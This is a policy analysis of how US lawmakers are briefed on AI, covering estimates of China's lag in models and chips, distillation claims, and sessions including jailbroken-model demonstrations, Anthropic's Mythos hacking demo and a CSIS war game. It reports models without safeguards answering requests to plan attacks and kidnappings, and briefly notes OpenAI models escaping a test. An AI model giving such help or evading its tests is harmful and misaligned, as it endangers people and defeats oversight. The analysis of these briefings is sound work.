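McCaul's figure was one of several estimates circulating in 2026. Testifying in April, Mahmood told the select committee on China that the gap was "generally considered" to be about seven months, and cited an average since 2023 calculated by Epoch AI, a research group. Politico put the gap at six to twelve months in June. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking. In December, Raschka (2026) estimated a lag of roughly three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

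| Source | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, June 2026 | 6–12 months | China and the United States in general |
| McCaul, July 2026 | 3–5 months | No test named |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | Chinese models and the US frontier, on a general index |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | Two Chinese open-weight models, on hacking tests |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Best open-weight model, on a hacking index |
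| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Best open-weight model, on a general index |

The measured figures are all calculated in roughly the same way, by taking the trailing model's best score, finding when a leading model first reached it, and counting the time in between. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

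The estimated gap depends on the test, even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker based on another general index, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap it has recorded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the same model five months behind on a set of 70 short hacking tasks. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best American model for hacking at the time.

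GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, shows the same pattern with smaller differences. It trails by 3.4 months on the general index, four on the short tasks, and just under seven on the simulated attack. AISI treats the attack results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job. Still, Chinese models consistently look closest on broad collections of short questions and further behind on long, practical work, which matters most to someone defending a power grid.

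Public tests probably understate how far behind the trailing models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known tests. According to the analysis, the private figure may also be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

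The estimate also depends on which models are counted. "Open-weight" and "Chinese" overlap heavily in 2026 but are different categories. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average, and a few months later it gave the seven-month average for Chinese models. Part of the difference is probably that the best open-weight model was sometimes American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out only 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count. By December 2026 the leading American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, at 177 days, so open-weight figures now depend on the Chinese laboratories. These figures still leave out any Chinese model whose weights stay private.

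An average since 2023 is also a poor estimate of the current gap. On the open-source tracker, the gap peaked at nearly ten months around December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and fell to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed less, from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven. A briefer who quotes the long-run average in late 2026 is including a period when Chinese models were much weaker.

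The estimate also depends on the date of the calculation, because the gap grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, with no change in the model. If Moonshot waited six months between releases and no other Chinese company released anything better, the gap would climb from two months to about eight and then drop back. Other companies do release models, so the real swing is smaller. Even so, two honest briefers could give figures months apart because one spoke the week before a launch and the other the week after. In July, when McCaul gave his number, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts saying that Moonshot's new model could narrow the gap to "weeks".

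The best-supported estimate of the gap in general ability in early December 2026 is about three months on public tests, with a good chance that private tests would show a larger gap. For hacking, the estimate is six to seven months. If McCaul was talking about hacking, as the setting suggests, his range was probably too short.

Legislators cannot judge from a gap in months whether the trailing model is already dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, which it had just placed six to seven months behind, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A hospital running an old browser could be vulnerable to such attacks despite the American lead.

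### Allowing for unreleased models

All of these figures compare models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the effect on the gap is simple to work out:

*Gap between laboratories = gap between public releases + time the American company held its model back − time the Chinese company held its model back.*

Kimi K3.1 Pro can serve as an example. Its weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, was already using the model through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, 12 days before the weights appeared, which cuts the public gap to 52 days. Suppose Moonshot had finished the model that same day. The result then depends on how long Anthropic had its own model before release, for which the values below are assumptions and not estimates:

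- 30 days, the longest period of early government access under the June 2026 executive order: 52 + 30 = 82 days, or under three months.
- 90 days: 52 + 90 = 142 days, or nearly five months.
- 180 days: 52 + 180 = 232 days, or more than seven and a half months.

The estimate for the same pair of models can therefore move from Raschka's answer to beyond Epoch AI's long-run average, depending on how long a company held its model before release. If Moonshot also held its model for 90 days, the middle case falls back to 52 days. American companies can tell Congress their holding times, and a committee should ask for them. The Chinese holding time is a much better target for spies, because nobody outside the company can measure it. A classified estimate that differs from the public ones should come with this kind of explanation. Without one, the difference may only reflect an older test.

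### Chips and data centres

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, among the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

Outside researchers can estimate a rival country's AI capability without secret information. One group bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building, because a building's cooling capacity limits how much electricity its computers can use. They excluded buildings with too little cooling for AI chips and checked the others for signs of use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or the coloured blur of a turning fan. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer that the buildings held about 105,000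 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

To compare these chips with American ones, they converted them into "H100-equivalents", the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the newer chips come to nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents and the whole site to 81,000, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the Huawei site could have from about 3% to 12% of its capacity.

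This gap can also be measured in time. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Huawei site at 81,000 in August 2026. By that measure, a leading Chinese site is two years behind, while the best Chinese models are a few months behind. Epoch AI projects that the Huawei site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, when another building, under construction in August 2026, should open.

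National estimates also suggest that China is behind in computing power, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a single site. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), roughly an eighth of the world's total. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia because it makes fewer and weaker chips. These figures may overstate the computing power China can use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, so developers get less out of them.

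Chinese companies stay so close with so much less hardware partly because some of the hardware they use is outside China. According to Parekh's summary of The Information's reporting, Moonshot gets the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips from data centres abroad, and used those chips to train Kimi K3. Satellite images of Inner Mongolia would not show any of them. Chan also points to more efficient model designs, chip smuggling and copying. Reaching a level of capability also takes fewer resources once someone else has shown it is possible.

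A company needs computing power to try out new ideas and run its models for customers, as well as for the final training run. With an eighth of the world's chips, China could plausibly have one excellent model but lack the capacity to run it at American scale.

The two gaps tend to support different policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites the chip gap as a reason to keep export controls, and estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029. Someone arguing that the controls have failed would cite the model gap instead. Chan thought the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the short term but might speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. A member who is briefed on only one gap should ask about the other.

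### The evidence of copying

Distillation, or training on a rival model's outputs, is the explanation for the small model gap that Congress has heard most about. A White House memo alleged "industrial-scale" copying of American models. The most specific public numbers come from the companies. In his April testimony, Mahmood cited Anthropic's report of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with the Chinese developer MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million of those exchanges. He said OpenAI, Google and xAI had also made accusations.

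The charge is more credible because several competing companies describe the same behaviour. But they all also compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs or check how the companies traced accounts to particular firms. A committee could ask to see a sample of the logs, or have CAISI examine them.

Mahmood's two further arguments are weaker. The first is that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT, as a model trained on ChatGPT's answers might. But the public internet is also full of those answers, and a company could pick them up without using fake accounts. He also argued that Chinese models stay a steady few months behind, which copying would produce and independent work would not. On the open-source tracker, however, the lag has ranged from about ten months to about two. Shared research, staff who move between companies and delayed access to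 the same chips could also keep a follower at a fairly regular distance.

The witnesses at that hearing agreed that copying happens but disagreed about how much of China's progress it explains. Mahmood said that Chinese AI development is "largely founded" on it, but conceded that its effect on the pace of Chinese progress is hard to estimate. Chan called the copying serious and worth preventing, but said that it "can only improve models to a limited extent" and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. Chan's view fits the public evidence better. The logs show that Chinese firms took a lot of material, but nobody has shown how good their models would have been without it.

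(The best-tested evidence of theft concerns something else. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing more than two thousand pages of AI trade secrets. That case involved documents and an insider, so it doesn't establish anything about distillation.)

Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and that the models' text carries a statistical fingerprint. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. The stricter policing is a rough test of whether Chinese models have kept up by copying. If they fall further behind over the next year, that explanation will look stronger.

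Two developments have already compromised the test. On 19 November a US rule took effect that requires licences for data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, if they host advanced chips for Chinese users. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A wider gap in 2027 could therefore come from the chip rule, the crackdown or both. Copying also hasn't stopped, because Chinese developers have turned to Google's models instead, as The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported.

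Analysts should also check whether reports of the nine-month figure are independent. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in late November, within days of The Information's report. Both may draw on the same conversations at DeepSeek, in which case a briefer who cites both is relying on a single source.

Today's gap may be the wrong measure for lawmakers considering a slowdown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggest asking how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, staff and data from what it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation. The more China depends on what it gets from the United States, the less it could catch up during an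 American pause, because it would have fewer new models to copy. The dispute between Mahmood and Chan therefore matters for legislation. If Mahmood is right, a pause is less risky than "three months behind" makes it sound.

### Military use

The model gap and the chip gap don't measure what the Chinese armed forces do with AI. An army has to buy a system, connect it to its secure networks, train people on it and trust it enough to rely on it. It can do all of this with a year-old model, and having the best model doesn't guarantee that it will. A drone that recognises vehicles may not use a frontier model at all.

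Evidence about military use has to come from other sources, such as purchasing records, exercises, captured equipment and spying. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from Chinese military units and state defence companies. Outsiders can repeat such work only while China keeps publishing contracts, and a contract does not show that the equipment works.

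The US intelligence agencies' public Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025 judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It also said that the Chinese military probably plans to use large language models for deception, fake news and network attacks. Both statements describe intentions and do not establish how far the military has progressed.

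Public testimony can blur the difference between selling intelligence to a combatant, which is itself serious, and supplying the AI inside a weapon. Mahmood told the committee that Iran had recently attacked American forces with "weapons systems powered by Chinese AI technology", but the headline of the Washington Post article he cited is about Chinese firms marketing war intelligence that "exposed" US forces. A member who heard the claim in a closed session would want to know which of these happened and whether the AI was near the frontier.

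### Probability and confidence

American intelligence analysts have to express their judgements in a standard vocabulary. The rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which came out of the reforms that followed the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. It gives each phrase a range of probability:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
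| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The ranges matter because ordinary readers interpret these words differently. The agencies' judgement that the Chinese military "probably" plans to use language models for deception leaves a 20–45% chance that it does not. Members of Congress and their committees do not have to use the scale. In 2025 the House select committee on China said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. That phrase is not on the scale, though it sounds like an intelligence judgement, and the committee attached no number to it.

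Analysts also state their confidence in a judgement, normally as high, moderate or low, to describe how good the evidence is rather than how likely the event is. Suppose two analysts both say there is a 60% chance that a Chinese company will match a certain American model by March. One has tested the company's last six models and plotted the trend, while the other has a single report from a source who may have been boasting. One new piece of information could move the second analyst's estimate to 20% or 90% but would hardly change the first's. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers tend to merge them, and could easily remember "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" as "high" and "attack".

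A number of months needs the same treatment. "Three to five months" looks like a careful range, but McCaul did not say how likely the true figure was to fall inside it. Cottier and Bye did so for their data centre. Their range was so wide that the top was almost four times the bottom, which is less impressive to hear in a briefing and a good deal more useful. A briefer could put the position in early December 2026 like this:

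On public tests of general ability, the best open-weight Chinese model matches what American companies had released about three months earlier. The gap in hacking ability is very likely longer. We have low confidence in any estimate for unreleased models, because we do not know how long Chinese companies wait before releasing them.

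## How the sessions are run: official briefings, demonstrations and a war game

Congress has heard about AI from officials reading out assessments, from engineers running a model on a screen, and from a simulated war. The format affects what members remember afterwards and how much of it they can check. These are the sessions with the most detail on the public record:

| Date | Format | Who ran it | Who attended |
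|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | Classified briefing | Five senior officials | 59 to about 70 senators |
| 22 April 2026 | Closed-door demonstration | Government researchers | House members and staff |
| 23 April 2026 | Two classified briefings | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | House Homeland Security staff |
| 13 May 2026 | Closed-door demonstration | Anthropic | House Homeland Security members |
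| 21 July 2026 | Closed-door war game | A think tank | Members and staff of two House committees |

### The all-senators briefing of July 2023

The 2023 classified briefing covered only the use of AI by the US military and its adversaries, Axios (2023) reported. In his letter to senators on the Sunday before the session, Schumer said their committees would remain the "key drivers" of legislation, according to Elkind's *Senate to receive classified brief on AI threats and national security* (2023).

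The five speakers were Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence; Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office; Trey Whitworth, who headed the agency that analyses satellite imagery; and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The panel suited the subject because only officials could tell senators what the armed forces were doing with AI. But all five worked for the executive branch, so none had a reason to dispute the administration's account, and the companies that built the leading models were not there.

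Accounts of attendance at the classified session differ. That morning, Schumer said close to 70 senators had attended the previous, unclassified briefing. The next day he said "roughly 70 Members" had attended the classified one, a turnout he called even better than the first. Both statements are in the Congressional Record (2023). Senator Mike Rounds, who helped organise the sessions, told Fox News (2023) that 59 senators attended the classified one. His number sounds like a count, while Schumer, who was pleased with the turnout, seems to have been estimating. On either figure, at least a quarter of the Senate missed the classified session.

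Senators reacted to the session quite differently. Chris Coons was "more concerned than ever" and wanted legislation. Tim Kaine said he was no more concerned than before but understood American and Chinese abilities in more detail. Joni Ernst felt good about the country's position, while Eric Schmitt called the military contest "very existential". Rounds thought the session had made colleagues who did not specialise in the subject aware of how much the armed forces already relied on AI.

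They disagreed less about the briefing's depth. Markwayne Mullin, now the homeland security secretary, described it as an introduction at "a 30,000-foot level", according to The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*. Marco Rubio, then the top Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, said he did not know enough about AI to understand what Congress would be regulating. Two other senators told reporters that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily true, which they could have learned without a classified briefing. These remarks are weak evidence about the secret part, since senators could repeat only what was unclassified. Still, if Mullin was right, much of the session probably did not need to be secret.

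Schumer said Republican colleagues had praised the briefing as "a real back-and-forth" and not just people reading from a piece of paper, but a session of this size leaves little time for follow-up questions. If officials had spent half of a two-hour session on their opening remarks, 60 senators would have had a minute each for questions and answers. The format works for introducing the subject to a whole chamber and telling every senator the same thing on the same day, but a senator who wants to press an official on how an agency reached a judgement needs a smaller meeting.

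Schumer said the next day that action on AI would take months. Government scientists gave senators a third briefing on 26 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer’s third briefing on AI* (2023). The Senate then held expert forums in the autumn.

### Models without safeguards

At a session on 22 April 2026, House members could type questions into AI models that had no working safeguards and so answered requests that a commercial chatbot would refuse. Researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security, brought American and foreign models and hid the models' names. The session was open to all House members, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a press release that reprints Politico's report.

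NCITE also presented a comparison of two models that its researchers had asked to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the one without them gave instructions. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it answered in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models without safeguards had also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

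The comparison is good evidence that safeguards change what a model will answer, but it shows little about how much the answers would help an attacker. A model asked about a nuclear bomb might give a school textbook's account of fission, or something wrong that sounds right, and few members could tell either from a working design. Neither Politico nor the committee reported any check of the answers' accuracy or any comparison with what an ordinary web search would find.

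Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives beyond what people can already get. To measure it, they could give the same task to three groups, one with a search engine, one with a normal chatbot and one with a model that has no safeguards. Specialists would score the results without knowing which group produced them. Members would need to see only the scores, so nobody would have to display a dangerous plan. If the search group did nearly as well as the group using the model without safeguards, the model would be adding little. Even then it might matter somewhat, because it saves effort and answers follow-up questions, and some would-be attackers would give up if they had to search for an hour.

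Concealing the models' names avoided advertising them, but it also meant that members could not tell whether they were using a new model or a two-year-old one, or which developer to question about it. NCITE could have given the names to committee staff in confidence.

The members who spoke to reporters were alarmed. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he saw "very scary" and said "guardrails need to be attached", Axios reported. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, stressed that most of the tools were available off the shelf and said Congress was "light years behind".

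Ogles's observation makes Pfluger's remedy harder to apply. A law requiring companies to keep safeguards on their own chatbots would do little about a model already available to download without them. Congress would have to look at how developers release model weights, or at how to protect the likely targets. A demonstration that contrasts a safe model with an unsafe one makes adding safeguards seem like the obvious answer, so the briefers needed to explain which models a new rule could still affect.

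### The company briefings and the Mythos demonstration

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their classified briefings to the committee's staff the next day. A committee aide told Axios that the companies covered recent developments in their models and what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure. Both companies were working at the time to get federal agencies access to their new models. It is unclear why the sessions had to be classified, since a company's own test results usually are not.

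The companies briefed separately, which probably made it easier for each to discuss unreleased work without a competitor listening. It also meant that neither could correct the other. Staff can compensate by sending both the same written questions, such as how often a model succeeds at a given hacking task and who outside the company has checked. Similar answers from two rivals are more convincing than an answer from one, except on subjects such as Chinese copying, where their interests coincide.

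On 13 May, Anthropic gave the committee's members one of the first live demonstrations of its Mythos model to Congress. Logan Graham, from the team that attacks the company's own models to find their weaknesses, led it with Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Graham had testified on a similar subject the previous December, alongside a Google executive, in an open hearing where he answered on the record (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). The May session let members see the model at work, but it was closed, so the public had to rely on what attendees chose to repeat.

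Some attendees described the demonstration more dramatically than others. An aide said that members saw how advanced AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". In late June, Garbarino told the news outlet Punchbowl that Anthropic had instructed Mythos to find a flaw in a bank's system and empty accounts, and that the model did so and could then find and fix the flaw. The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) repeated his account.

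The bank was presumably a mock-up, since robbing a real one would be a crime, and the difficulty of the task depends on how the company built it. A committee could have asked:

- Did someone plant the flaw, and was it of a kind already well known?
- How many systems did the model fail to break into while the company was preparing the demonstration?
- What did a human operator do, before and during the run?
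- Can an older model that anyone can use do the same thing?

The question about failures is the most important, because members who saw a single success could not work out a success rate from it. If a model could break into only one in ten of the systems it tried, a presenter could still choose to show only that one. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and independent tests do find Mythos-class models very capable at hacking.

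Members asked how to preserve the American lead in computing power and keep advanced chips from China, and whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon was affecting other agencies' use of its models, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. They also asked about CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, which reportedly lacked full access to Mythos. The session also covered water systems and other services with little money for security. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said the session had "made clear that we have entered a new era of cyber threats", according to Nickel and Miller's *New era of cyber threats* (Politico, 2026).

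The aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is also the one a company selling such a model would want, and the demonstration led towards it by moving from breaking into a system to repairing it. An independent specialist in the room could have asked whether the agencies had enough engineers to fix all the flaws a model like Mythos would find.

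Three of the lawmakers best placed to act on the demonstration missed it: Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat; Ogles; and Delia Ramirez, the top Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee. Ramirez's office said staff would brief her. Ogles was planning to chair a hearing on Mythos at the time, so he would have depended on other people's accounts of the model. Committee Democrats also asked for a classified session with Anthropic, but it is unclear whether they got one.

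Press reports also misreported the April session. In April, Garbarino said an unnamed model had produced a kidnapping plan in under three seconds. Punchbowl's June report also left the model unnamed but gave the time as 30 seconds. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) then presented the plan as something Anthropic had demonstrated. Readers of that article would think Mythos had helped plan a kidnapping in front of Congress, but the April session was about models without safeguards and a different organisation ran it. Both sessions were closed, so there was no transcript to check. A one-page public note of who showed what, issued the same day, would have prevented most of these errors.

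Garbarino also told Punchbowl that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on. He feared that someone at home could use AI to shut down a gas pipeline or put too much chlorine in a town's water. These fears may be realistic, but they go well beyond what a demonstration on a banking system can show, because industrial equipment differs from banking software and a model skilled with one may not be skilled with the other.

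General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, briefed the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, on Mythos. Warner confirmed the briefing to Politico but gave no details. The NSA was reportedly using the model, so Rudd could have told them how it performed on real government systems, which Anthropic may not have known. Between them, the two committees had seen Anthropic's demonstration and heard from a government user, but there is no public sign that anyone compared the two accounts.

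The House committee followed up in public in June, when Ogles's subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is changing cybersecurity, the House Committee on Homeland Security reported. News broke in July that OpenAI models had escaped a test and that a further incident had involved Anthropic's. On 10 August, 19 House members led by Greg Casar and Ramirez asked the Speaker to arrange open hearings with both companies' chief executives, according to MeriTalk. They wanted the executives to answer "under oath" and the public to hear from independent experts. By 2 December, House Democrats were signalling investigations of AI companies and new rules, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). The incidents seem to have prompted this more than the closed sessions did.

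### A war game with an AI opponent

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a war game for the House committees on homeland security and China on 21 July 2026. Members of both parties played the US government, making decisions instead of listening. Their opponent was Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), reporters heard the opening remarks and received a summary of the scenario before the organisers asked them to leave so that members could speak candidly.

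The game was set in the summer of 2027. In the scenario, China begins a huge military exercise that in effect seals off Taiwan, and US intelligence sees preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten "attack surfaces". Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were stolen credentials, misinformation, false sensor data, logistics software, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A side won on a surface if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

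The game had three moves. Members first spread their defences widely, and the Red Kraken agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. Members then protected the main transport hubs, and the agent hit the ports again, along with the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers, terminals and government customers. In the last move, the agent attacked AI-enabled logistics software that members had left undefended, corrupting the information planners use to schedule cargo. CSIS concluded that China could gain time in a crisis by causing delay and confusion, without doing much permanent damage.

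Much of this follows from the rules. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and Red Kraken could see where members had placed theirs, as CSIS's description of it "responding" suggests. If members put two tokens on every surface, Red Kraken could put five on each of four surfaces and win all four, leaving members with none. If members put five on each of four surfaces, Red Kraken could win the six empty ones with three tokens each. An attacker that moves second will find the gaps under these rules even if it has no information about China. Real attackers often do have that advantage, so the rule is defensible, but the game could not have tested whether they do.

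CSIS also built other assumptions into the exercise. *Congressional Wargame on AI-Enabled Cyber Threats to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), CSIS's event page, says the exercise was about China obtaining AI as capable as Mythos, so members could not learn from it whether or when that would happen. Half of the attack surfaces involved AI or data, which made attacks on them very likely. The date was also an assumption. Defense One noted that US spy agencies had judged earlier that year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. A war game does not need a likely scenario, but members should not treat 2027 as a forecast.

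The agent's realism is the hardest assumption to judge. CSIS considers it effective at mimicking Beijing, but its training material included CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy, so its moves partly reflected the organisers' views. In an earlier university war game about Taiwan, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), human and AI teams each played the US National Security Council. The humans kept escalating, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. That AI had a different role from Red Kraken, so the results do not contradict each other, but how aggressively an AI plays may depend on its design and instructions as much as on the country it represents. Rerunning the scenario with an agent built by someone else would help to separate these influences.

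Members could learn directly what it is like to make decisions with too little information. They had to choose which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the private companies that own most ports and railways. They also had to judge whether moving forces would deter China or provoke it. Even a legislator who doubts the scenario learns something useful about the law on finding that nobody in the room knows which agency can order a port to disconnect its software.

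Michael McCaul, who led the members, described several lessons to Inside Cybersecurity afterwards. He doubted whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of AI agents to simulate an opponent's decisions, a doubt the game could reasonably prompt. He also said Taiwan is "ill-prepared militarily". That may be true, but the game did not test it, because players were defending American transport networks.

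Drawing on the game, CSIS recommended a lasting renewal of the law on sharing information about cyber threats, more money for state and local cyber defence, and more games with AI agents. It also proposed that Congress test draft bills against such an agent, working with "nonpartisan think tanks like CSIS". The case for renewing the law predates the game and doesn't depend on it. Testing bills is an interesting idea, but a bill could do well simply because it defends against the attacks the test's designers thought of, and CSIS would benefit from the work.

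Lawmakers on the House Select Committee on the CCP had already played a war game about Taiwan in April 2023, also set in 2027, with maps and markers like those of the board game Risk, according to Knickmeyer's *Lawmakers war-game conflict with China, hoping to deter one*. The committee came away wanting to "arm Taiwan to the teeth" and clear a $19 billion backlog of weapons sales. The New Statesman (2023) remarked that it was easy to question the value of lawmakers playing at war for a couple of hours, but the experts who ran the game were impressed by how seriously members took it. Both points seem fair, since an evening's game can make a problem vivid but leaves no time to try a different strategy and see whether the result changes.

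### Choosing a format

An organiser has to decide whether to invite members or staff. Members cast the votes and can call hearings, and they are more likely to act on something they saw for themselves. Staff can usually stay longer, ask more routine but more useful questions, and keep notes that are still available after an election. For AI, it is probably best to hold the staff session first and the members' session a week later, so that staff can send the briefer written questions in between. The House committee followed roughly this order in April and May 2026, but held its sessions three weeks apart. In the House, only committee aides could attend a staff session on the most restricted intelligence.

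A classified briefing is worthwhile when lawmakers' questions involve intelligence reports, an unpatched vulnerability, or the government's own use of a model. Democrats on the House committee may have wanted a classified session with Anthropic for reasons like these. A general explanation of how models work, or a demonstration on a mock bank, needs at most a private, unclassified session. An organiser who is unsure can hold an unclassified session and move to a SCIF for the last half hour.

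Whether to use a talk or a demonstration depends on what members doubt. If they doubt that a model can do something at all, a live run settles the question faster than slides. But a demonstration is poor evidence of how often the model succeeds, how it compares with older tools, or how it would perform against a defended target. Members need this information to write a rule. In a few minutes, a briefer can give the success rate over many attempts and the result of the same task on an older public model. A war game is better for finding gaps in authority and coordination. It takes far more preparation, though, and participants can mistake an assumption for a finding more easily than in the other formats.

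Most of these sessions had briefers from one side only. A single briefer can go into more depth, and a company will say more about an unreleased model if its competitors and critics are absent. But members then have to notice the weak points themselves. At the public hearing in April 2026, Mahmood and Chan disagreed about copying, which showed members where the uncertainty lay. It is harder to find opposing briefers for a classified session because the critic needs a clearance too. An organiser could invite a dissenting analyst from a second agency, or ask CAISI to comment on a company's claims. The critic should see the material a few days early, because it is hard to challenge a technical claim on first hearing.

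### Signs that a session is failing

Some warning signs appear before a session starts. If the chair of the relevant subcommittee and its top Democrat both say they can't attend, as happened with Mythos, the organiser should consider holding a second session. Other warning signs are briefers who all report to the same boss and an agenda as broad as the one Schumer proposed in September 2026.

During the session, an organiser can listen for questions about numbers and conditions. If members ask only about the race with China or which agency has access, they have probably accepted the central claim without examining it. It is also a bad sign if the briefer cannot say what evidence would change the assessment, or answers every hard question by promising to reply in writing later.

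Lawmakers' suspicion that officials are holding something back can ruin a briefing, even if the officials are not. After the classified Senate briefing on the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, Senator Richard Blumenthal said there was "so much more that we need to know", Deseret News (2025) reported. The White House and Congress were then in dispute over leaks, and some Democrats doubted that they would get the full assessment. Officials in that position do better to say at the start which subjects are off limits and why, and whether the agencies disagree.

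The clearest sign that a session went wrong is that members can later describe how they felt but not what they saw. Pfluger called the models without safeguards "scary" and Garbarino said the same of Mythos, but a colleague couldn't tell the two apart from that word. An organiser can check for this a week later by asking a few attendees, separately, to write down what the briefers showed, under what conditions, and what they left uncertain. If one remembers three seconds and another thirty, or they name different models, the organiser should send everyone a corrected account before somebody repeats the wrong one in a hearing.

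## What lawmakers learn from open sources, and whether briefings change their minds

Members of Congress learn most of what they know about AI from unclassified sources, including hearings, private talks, reports from their own research services, lobbyists, and the chatbots on their office computers. Outsiders can check much of this material, so errors are easier to catch than in a classified briefing. However, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and outside funders pay for some of the technical staff who have partly replaced it.

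### The briefings and Insight Forums of 2023

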